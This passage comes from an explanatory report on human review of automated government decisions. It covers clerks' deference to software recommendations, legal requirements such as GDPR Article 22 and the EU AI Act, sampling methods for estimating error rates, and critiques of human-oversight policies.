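Several of the systems described earlier had this imbalance. Polish clerks feared getting into trouble for changing profiles, and Croydon's visa clerks needed a manager's approval to contradict the colour rating. Neither office tried a different rule for comparison, so the override rates can't show how much the imbalance contributed to deference.

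There is little direct evidence on how accountability affects deference. Bengio and colleagues say the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, and they list greater accountability among the remedies researchers have proposed for automation outside AI. They don't say how large the effect is or compare responsibility for overrides with responsibility for every decision.

In the greenhouse gas experiment, half of the workers could win a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, an incentive that only loosely resembles accountability. The chance of a bonus had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A larger bonus might have worked, but Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best on a difficult task. Making clerks responsible for every decision won't help them catch errors that they don't know how to recognise.

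It could also lead a clerk who expects blame for any mistake to re-route cases she could have decided, or to ask applicants for documents she doesn't need. And the responsibility is only nominal unless somebody checks the recommendations that clerks accept, and Croydon's managers had no time for random checks.

### Explanations and confidence labels

An explanation can help a clerk find an error if it points to something she can check. In Anna's case, "refuse because the employer reported a resignation" would direct the clerk to the disputed fact and perhaps to the dismissal letter, while a score of 0.61 for "employer response code" would not. But an explanation can also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive, since people may treat a stated reason as a sign that the software has assessed the case properly.

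Studies conflict on the effects of giving reviewers more information. In some research covered by the survey of explainable AI studies, people spent more time considering a recommendation when they also saw evidence against it, but in other research such evidence only added mental effort. One study found that information about how a model had been trained and where it was weak reduced automation bias, while two others found no effect from similar information. The survey suggests that people who can read the source text need less explanation than people who have to judge a prediction based on many variables, but this is a hypothesis drawn from comparing different studies.

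Evidence from officials is sparse. In the Dutch police experiment, explanations didn't increase officers' trust in the recommendations. The pathologists' screen marked the cells the AI had detected and showed examples to explain its reasoning, but the pathologists still moved towards wrong estimates. Rosbach and colleagues think the explanations may have increased reliance, but they didn't test a version without explanations. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people verify the output independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

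An AI that highlights the important passages in a long file saves reading time, but the survey reports that tired users may look only at those passages.

Confidence labels can also affect how often reviewers defer. In the aircraft experiment, some advice came from a source described as extensively tested, and some from one described as still in testing. Cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time in the first case and 4.6% in the second, while the public hardly distinguished between them (11.7% and 11.4%). The paper treats the cadets' behaviour as a sign of good judgment, and giving more weight to a tested system would be sensible in real life. In the experiment, though, advice from the tested source was no more likely to be right, so the label didn't help cadets tell good advice from bad.

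Clerks could face the same problem with software whose reported confidence is right on average but too high for some groups, because they would check those groups' cases least.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

A clerk who sees the recommendation before forming her own view may read the file looking for support for it. If she forms her view first, she can compare it with the recommendation. The survey of explainable AI studies reports that showing people a recommendation before they had formed a view increased their reliance on it. It also cites three studies that link forming a view first to more appropriate use of AI and more accurate decisions.

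Answering before seeing the advice doesn't remove deference. The cadets and the pathologists all did this, and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how many more mistakes people would have made that way. Committing to an answer early could also make clerks too stubborn. The cadets often failed to take correct advice, which is consistent with this but has other possible explanations.

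The main objection to this method is the time it takes. If a clerk needs 10 minutes to decide a simple case by hand and another minute to compare her decision with the recommendation, she spends 11 minutes, one more than she would without the software. The method makes sense if the office wants better decisions and doesn't need to save time.

A version that takes less clerk time would hide the recommendation at first in a random 10% of cases. In the invented office with 60,000 simple cases a year, where a review takes 4.5 minutes including re-routing, this would add about 39,000 minutes, or half a clerk's working year. It would also record what clerks decide without the software in 6,000 cases, and the office could measure deference by comparing those decisions with the ones in the other 90%. Clerks would still see the recommendation first in most cases, so this version would help more with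 measuring deference than with reducing it.

| Condition | Effect on deference | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overriding takes extra work | Increases it, but also prevents mistaken overrides | Fair: a large randomised experiment, but a weak effect in online workers |
| Time pressure | Probably increases it | Weak: 28 pathology staff and conflicting earlier studies, none with daily targets |
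| Expertise in the task | Reduces it | Fair for the direction: several studies of professionals, but no random assignment |
| Advice matches the reviewer's own view | Makes acceptance more likely, which isn't deference in itself | Fair: an experiment with Dutch police officers |
| Errors are rare | Probably increases it | Weak for casework: an older review of automation, and no effect in a short experiment |
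| Clerk answers only for overrides | Probably increases it | Very weak: plausible incentives and office records without a comparison |
| Explanations | Varies with the task and the user | Conflicting, with little evidence from officials |
| High-confidence label | Increases acceptance among cadets, not among the public | Weak: one experiment in which the label was uninformative |
| Clerk decides before seeing the advice | Probably reduces it | Weak to fair: a few studies of experts, none of them in benefits or visa offices |

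## Legal standards and quality checks for human review

Several laws limit what an agency can automate by requiring a person to take part in decisions with serious effects. None of those below sets a minimum review time, so a clerk who signs every recommendation in 30 seconds may formally comply. An agency therefore needs other evidence that its clerks are actually reviewing cases, and collecting it also takes clerk time.

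### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as the refusal of a benefit. Article 22 allows these decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises them and protects the person's rights. Agencies mostly rely on the last exception. Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act expressly permits automated decisions, which helps explain how software can decide 74% of parental benefit applications there.

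Under the SCHUFA judgment of the EU's highest court, *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a national law of this kind must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. Clerks then do their work after the decision instead of before it. If an office makes 60,000 automated decisions a year, 1% of them lead to a request for a clerk, and each request takes an hour, clerks need 600 hours a year for these requests.

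The SCHUFA judgment makes it harder for a government agency to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign each decision so that it isn't "solely" automated. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that estimate how likely a consumer is to repay a loan. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of the method but refused to disclose the factors and their weights. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

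The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22, and the applicant couldn't get an explanation from the bank either, because banks generally don't have the details of the calculation.

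The judgment suggests that in casework, a recommendation can count as the decision even if a clerk signs it, though how far this applies is uncertain. The case involved two separate companies, and the court reasoned in part that if the score did not count as a decision, the applicant could get an explanation from neither. That gap doesn't arise when an agency runs its own software, because the agency holds both the score and the decision. But the court's main concern was a score that largely determines the outcome, and a clerk who signs whatever her agency's software recommends creates the same problem.

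The German court inferred the score's influence from how often banks followed it, but high agreement doesn't prove deference. If clerks refuse 98 of every 100 claims that software recommends refusing, the agency could argue that they would have refused 95 of them without the recommendation. It can make that argument only if it knows what clerks decide on their own, so the judgment gives agencies a legal reason to measure deference.

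The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says they would turn the article from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a looser rule. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but final talks can't begin until the European Parliament has also agreed a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until the institutions agree on a text, the existing article applies.

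### "Meaningful" involvement in the UK

Britain relaxed its version of the rule in February 2026, when the provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that replace Article 22 in UK law took effect. An agency may now let software alone make most significant decisions, provided it informs people, lets them respond, and offers them human intervention and a way to contest the result. A stricter rule remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. Software can make those alone only under narrow conditions, such as explicit consent. Disability benefits and asylum claims depend on this kind of data, so the Act changes less for the agencies that decide them than for an agency that renews parking permits.

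Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or likely behaviour. As in the SCHUFA test, a signature isn't enough if the software has effectively settled the outcome.

Older principles of public law can also lengthen a review. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* summarises an 84-page opinion that three barristers wrote for the Open Rights Group on the Home Office's asylum tools. They argue that clerks must consider all the relevant evidence, so a clerk who relies on an AI summary instead of the full material may miss something the law requires her to weigh. They also argue that the department must investigate the tools' accuracy before using them, and that applicants have a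 right to see the summaries. The barristers wrote for a campaign group, and no court has adopted their opinion. If the opinion is correct, though, saving 23 minutes on each transcript, as clerks did, is lawful only where the clerk reads the whole transcript at some point.

Showing applicants the summaries would take more clerk time. If 10,000 applicants a year received one and a fifth replied with corrections, clerks would need 500 hours to check the replies at 15 minutes each. Applicants are well placed to spot mistakes about their own lives, so this might find errors in less staff time than having a specialist check a 50-page transcript.

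### The AI Act and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to help examine asylum and visa applications. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name.

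These duties don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

Article 14 doesn't cap the automation share. An agency might try to meet the rule on automation bias with a training course. In the invented office, a day's training for 28 clerks would take about 210 hours, while one extra minute on each of its 60,000 simple cases would take 1,000 hours. But awareness alone probably wouldn't change much, since the conditions that encourage deference, such as having to justify every override, would remain.

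The Act also covers less software than the GDPR does. Its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules people have written, including much Swedish benefit software. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated processing of personal data whatever the technique.

### Canada's directive and the American merit staff rule

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since April 2019, sorts federal systems into four levels by their likely impact. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but at the two higher levels people must intervene at specific points and a person must make the final decision.

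Canada's immigration department (IRCC) bans automated refusals, although it says section 186.1 of the country's immigration statute allows electronic systems to make decisions. The ban is therefore the department's own policy, which it could presumably drop more easily than Parliament could change the statute.

Under one of the strictest rules, only merit staff may interview applicants for US food aid or certify that they qualify. Merit staff are civil servants whom the state hires for their ability and protects from political pressure. Ho and colleagues trace the requirement to a 1977 law, which they think probably grew out of a 1970 act that promoted merit hiring in state and local government. Congress had required merit hiring for unemployment insurance since 1939, after reports that states were filling jobs through patronage. Merit hiring was therefore first meant to keep out incompetent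 and partisan clerks, decades before anyone proposed replacing clerks with software.

A study for the federal food aid agency interpreted the regulation as requiring that a merit worker "must make the final decision on every case", although the regulation doesn't contain those words. Under that interpretation, software may only "stage the case" by collecting and arranging information, so the automation share is zero. The agency's own summary concluded that workers would have as many tasks as before but might spend less time on each. Ho and colleagues also point out a possible loophole, because the statute regulates "personnel" and software arguably isn't personnel.

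The rules for unemployment benefit contradict each other. Guidance from 2021 allows only merit staff to analyze facts and forbids automated fraud findings. A 2012 handbook, however, permits automated decisions on some issues if the facts lead to only one conclusion. Under the handbook, software could perhaps have granted Anna's benefit if the bakery had confirmed the layoff, but not after the bakery reported that she had resigned.

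A rule that a person must decide each case can still leave that person little to do. Nevada arranged for Google to develop a tool that reads transcripts and evidence from benefit appeals and recommends a decision. The tool reportedly cuts the time for a decision from several hours to five minutes. Officials stress that a person reviews every case and investigates if they disagree with the recommendation. But a reviewer can't read a long transcript in five minutes, so they may have little basis for disagreeing.

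| Rule | Applies from | Limit on the automation share | Clerk time it requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | None if a law authorises automation with safeguards | Requests for human intervention |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | February 2026 | Mainly on decisions that use sensitive data | Requests for human intervention, and a meaningful review where a person must decide |
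| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 | None directly | Training and oversight for high-risk AI |
| Canada's directive | April 2019 | Zero at the two higher impact levels | A final decision by a person at those levels |
| US merit staff rule for food aid | 1977 | Zero, on the usual reading | An interview and a decision in nearly every case |

In the invented office, a rule that a clerk must decide all 60,000 simple cases requires 4,500 hours of work a year if she spends three minutes on each and re-routes 15%. If she signs each one in 30 seconds and re-routes none, it requires 500. How the office interprets "meaningful" therefore makes a difference of up to 4,000 hours a year, about three full-time clerks, and an agency short of staff has a strong incentive to interpret it loosely.

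### Sending approved cases back to clerks

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) has officers fully review some visitor visa applications that its software would otherwise have approved. IRCC describes the share only as "a certain percentage", so it is impossible to judge how much the check can detect.

If the invented office sent 2% of its automated cases to clerks, the clerks would fully process 1,200 extra cases a year at 10 minutes each, which would take 200 hours. Those applicants would also wait longer for a decision.

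The clerk shouldn't know that the software would have approved the application, because she may defer to it. In Canada, however, hiding the software's decision could bias officers toward refusal. A redirected application presumably reaches the officer without an automatic approval, and she may read that as a warning. She would then refuse more of the redirected applications, which would make the software look worse than it is. A senior officer should therefore decide who was right whenever the officer and the software disagree.

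Redirection tests only approvals. It can't show how many simple applications the software wrongly sent to the slow queue, so the office would need to sample that queue separately.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose clerks check *n* random cases and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, set this probability to 5% and take logarithms:

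*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the office checks 300 cases and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is under 1%. An office with a higher rate would find no errors in 300 cases less than 5% of the time.

The table uses the 22 minutes that an average case takes in the invented office.

| Claim about the error rate | Clean cases needed | Clerk hours |
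| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 3% | 100 | 37 |
| Under 1% | 300 | 110 |
| Under 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,100 |
| Under 0.01% | 30,000 | 11,000 |

Each tenfold improvement in the claim costs ten times as much. The last row would occupy eight or nine clerks for a year.

One error in 300 cases raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and the office would need about 474 cases with no more than one error to claim a rate under 1%. It also has to decide the sample size in advance. An office that keeps checking until its figures look good, or publishes only its best month, can make a poor system look sound. If the true error rate is 1% and the office checks 300 cases a month, it has a 45% chance of at least one month with no errors in a year. It should report the figure for the whole year, which would be about 36 errors in 3,600 cases.

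The formula also assumes that the checkers catch every error. If they miss half, 300 apparently clean cases support only the claim that the error rate is under 2%. Checkers who see the original decision may well miss some errors, for the same reasons that clerks defer to software.

Such samples can help an agency decide how quickly to relax its reviews. An agency might have clerks review the first 100 automated decisions before they take effect, check the next 400 afterwards, and then move to a weekly sample. If the clerks find no errors, the first 100 cases support only the conclusion that the error rate is under 3%, and all 500 support only the conclusion that it is under 0.6%.

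### Small groups and rare harms

A random sample of the whole caseload reveals little about a small group. If people with irregular earnings make up 2% of applicants, a sample of 300 contains about six of them. Even if all six cases are free of errors, the group's error rate could be as high as 39%. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 50%, but it is inaccurate for very small samples.) To get 300 such people by chance, the office would have to check 15,000 cases, which takes 5,500 hours. Checking 300 cases chosen at random from within the group takes 110 hours.

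The office then has to weight the results by each group's share of the caseload. Suppose it finds 30 errors among 300 people with irregular earnings, who make up 2% of the caseload, and 3 among 300 others. The overall error rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.2%. Combining the two samples without weighting would give 5.5%.

Rare harms are harder to find because the office may not know where to look. If one decision in 10,000 wrongly leaves a family without any income, an office with 100,000 cases a year would do this to about ten families a year. A random sample of 300 cases would have a 97% chance of missing all of them. The office could instead check every decision that stops someone's only payment, since those are the decisions that can cause this harm. If there are 2,000 of these a year, checking them all in full would take 733 hours, far less than the 11,000 hours in the table.

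Targeted checks find more errors per hour but can't give the overall error rate, because the selected cases aren't typical. An office that wants to find errors and also know how common they are needs a small random sample alongside the targeted one.

### Blind second decisions and test cases

Checking a sample of decisions shows an office whether they are right, but not whether the recommendation influenced the clerk. To test for that influence, a second clerk can decide the same case without seeing the recommendation or the first clerk's decision. She should still get the notes of any phone calls, because otherwise she would have less information than the first clerk had.

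Two clerks often disagree even without software, so one disagreement between a reviewer and a blind clerk, who doesn't see the software's recommendation, proves little. The office should compare how often each group matches the software. If reviewers match it in 95% of 500 cases and blind clerks match it in 88%, the recommendation probably changed about 35 decisions. To determine whether it improved them, a senior clerk would have to settle the cases where the reviewer and the blind clerk disagreed. At 22 minutes per case, 500 blind decisions take 183 hours, and settling 60 disagreements would take another 22 hours.

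Test cases take less staff time than real ones. Staff write an application with a known correct answer, attach a wrong recommendation and place it in the queue. In the invented example where wrong advice raised clerks' error rate from 40% to 70%, the office could detect the difference by giving about 42 test cases to some clerks with the wrong advice and to other clerks without it. Writing the cases might take an hour each, and deciding them would take about 31 hours, for a total of 73 hours. With real cases, only 5% of which come with wrong advice, the office would have to establish the correct answer in about 1,680 cases, which would take 616 hours.

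The US tax authority, the IRS, has decades of experience with a similar method. Ho and colleagues describe how evaluators phoned its helpline with tax questions to check how often staff answered correctly. An early audit by the GAO found that 87% of answers were right, but only 79% when staff passed the caller to a specialist. The IRS generally agreed that the questions were reasonable but criticised how the GAO designed its surveys. The IRS built its own test-call system in 1988, and the GAO had confirmed that it was reliable by 1989.

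The method also exposed a weak trial of automation. In 1989 the IRS tested a program that guided staff through questions for taxpayers. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy. The GAO objected that the IRS hadn't considered whether staff used the program properly, or at all, and the White House budget office refused to fund it without more testing. An agency that tests review software could make the same mistake by crediting the software for decisions where the clerk ignored it.

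Test cases also have limits. Staff can only plant the kinds of error they have thought of, and clerks may realise a case is a test if, for example, the invented employer never answers the phone. The GAO admitted that nobody knew what would make a set of tax questions representative. Test cases are therefore better for comparing clerks with and without advice than for estimating how many real decisions are wrong.

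### Checks before a decision takes effect

Most quality checks come after the decision, when the applicant may already have lost money. U.S. Digital Response found that food aid offices often use such checks to evaluate individual clerks, who can experience them as punishment. Arizona has a team that checks cases before the final decision. Its members come from several departments, and each must first pass a test on the rules.

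U.S. Digital Response compared the team's records with later quality control and identified criteria, based on income and benefit amounts, that could catch almost two-thirds of errors. The usefulness of these criteria depends on what share of cases meet them, which U.S. Digital Response doesn't report. If 5% of all decisions were wrong and the criteria selected a fifth of the cases, a reviewer would find one error in every six selected cases, compared with one in 20 across all cases. At 22 minutes per check, finding each error would take 2.2 hours instead of 7.3.

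U.S. Digital Response acknowledges that criteria like these can also put certain groups under closer scrutiny and make them wait longer. The remaining third of errors would get through unless somebody also sampled the other cases.

U.S. Digital Response suggests two ways to reduce the burden. In a pilot it proposed for North Carolina, the reviewer would finish processing the case instead of returning it to the first clerk. Agencies can also redesign the clerk's screen to highlight missing fields or a change of address before she finalises the case. That takes almost no reviewer time, but it relies on the clerk noticing her own mistake.

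### What appeals miss

Counting appeals takes no extra work, because the office has to handle them anyway. But appeals show only the errors that someone noticed and had the time and confidence to challenge. Applicants don't appeal wrongful approvals, and the Michigan fraud findings show how many wrongful accusations can go unappealed.

Differences in appeal rates can also make equally bad decisions look very different. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 500 people in each of two groups. In the first group 20% appeal, but in the second only 2% do, because fewer of them speak the language well. If every appeal succeeds, the office would record 100 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. If it retrained its software on these results, it would mostly correct the kinds of mistakes that people appeal.

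Appeals are still useful as leads. If staff spend 10 minutes on each of the 110 successful appeals, they can list the causes in about 18 hours. They can then search the whole caseload for decisions with the same fault, including decisions that were never appealed.

Lawsuits have a similar weakness. According to Ho and colleagues, a federal court refused to let Michigan's claimants sue as a group because their losses differed too much, which left four plaintiffs. Their case depended on the wording of the notices they had received, and the agency's supervisors won immunity. The state courts were more receptive and found that using an untested automated system had violated due process. Neither case settled how the agency should have designed or supervised its software.

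### Green's critique of human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals, that require or recommend human oversight of individual decisions, such as a judge considering a risk score before deciding on bail. Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do the checking the policies expect. Second, the policies make it acceptable for governments to use faulty or controversial software because a person is supposedly in control, and the agency and the vendor can then blame the clerk when something goes wrong.

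Given the field studies, the first claim is somewhat too strong. Hotline clerks in Allegheny County noticed some wrong scores, and in the Colorado trial children seemed to fare better when child-protection teams could see a score. But noticing some errors doesn't mean catching them reliably. The second claim holds even if clerks are good at review, as long as the agency relies on them without finding out how good they are. Many of the agencies described here relied on clerks in this way.

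Green would still allow algorithms and human review, but he proposes that an agency justify its software in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned form of human review works, and publish the justification for democratic review and approval. In his view, an agency shouldn't use software that is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, even with a clerk to check it.

Ho and colleagues also criticize review at the end of the process. They argue that a clerk who only approves finished recommendations provides the appearance of individual attention without the substance, and that her presence relieves the agency of pressure to fix the software's design. They recommend evaluation instead, with civil servants helping to design and test the software, auditing random samples of its decisions, tracking errors in different groups, and handling complex cases and appeals themselves.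 If clerks make errors in 15% of cases with a tool and 25% without it, the agency has a reason to use the tool that doesn't depend on faith in oversight.

Comparing software with clerks requires error rates for both. Wisconsin's unemployment agency calculated error rates of 5.5% to 26.8% for a tool that helped to clear held claims, while the federal quality measure for such decisions shows error rates of 29% to 33%. The tool's lower rates don't show that it was more accurate than clerks, because the federal measure also counts procedural faults such as a poor explanation. The agency also judged the tool by whether it matched clerks' earlier decisions, so a tool that repeated all their mistakes would have had an error rate of zero.

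Green disagrees with Ho and colleagues mainly about timing. Green wants evidence and approval before an agency uses the software. Ho and colleagues also favour testing beforehand, but they worry that heavy requirements at the start would keep agencies on manual systems that are just as harmful. Under one such manual system, Missouri's food aid office was so short of staff that applicants couldn't get through for a required interview, and it then refused them for missing it. Ho and colleagues would therefore allow small pilots with safeguards and put more weight on continuous checks afterwards.

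A six-month approval process would add about 4,500 cases to the backlog of the invented office that fell short by 9,100 cases a year. But Michigan's software made tens of thousands of false accusations in under two years, and a test on a few hundred old cases would probably have revealed the problem. A sensible compromise is to require prior approval for software that can refuse or accuse people, and to let agencies pilot software that only approves, as Canada's does, with random redirection from the first day.

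Evaluation can also become a formality. Ho and colleagues argue that existing American law already implies a duty to evaluate, but they concede that no statute clearly imposes one. California, for example, requires a review of large IT contracts, but the form consists of yes-or-no boxes about deadlines, budgets and contract terms. Wisconsin's agency rejected a call for continuous testing, apparently because it thought this meant retraining the software. Swedish agencies dropped routine checks of automated decisions, and no law forced them to explain why. Ho and colleagues suggest that agencies write the tests into purchasing contracts, set aside part of the budget for them, and require refunds if the software performs much worse than promised. That would make vendors care about the results, though the agency would still have to supply the clerks who check the sample.
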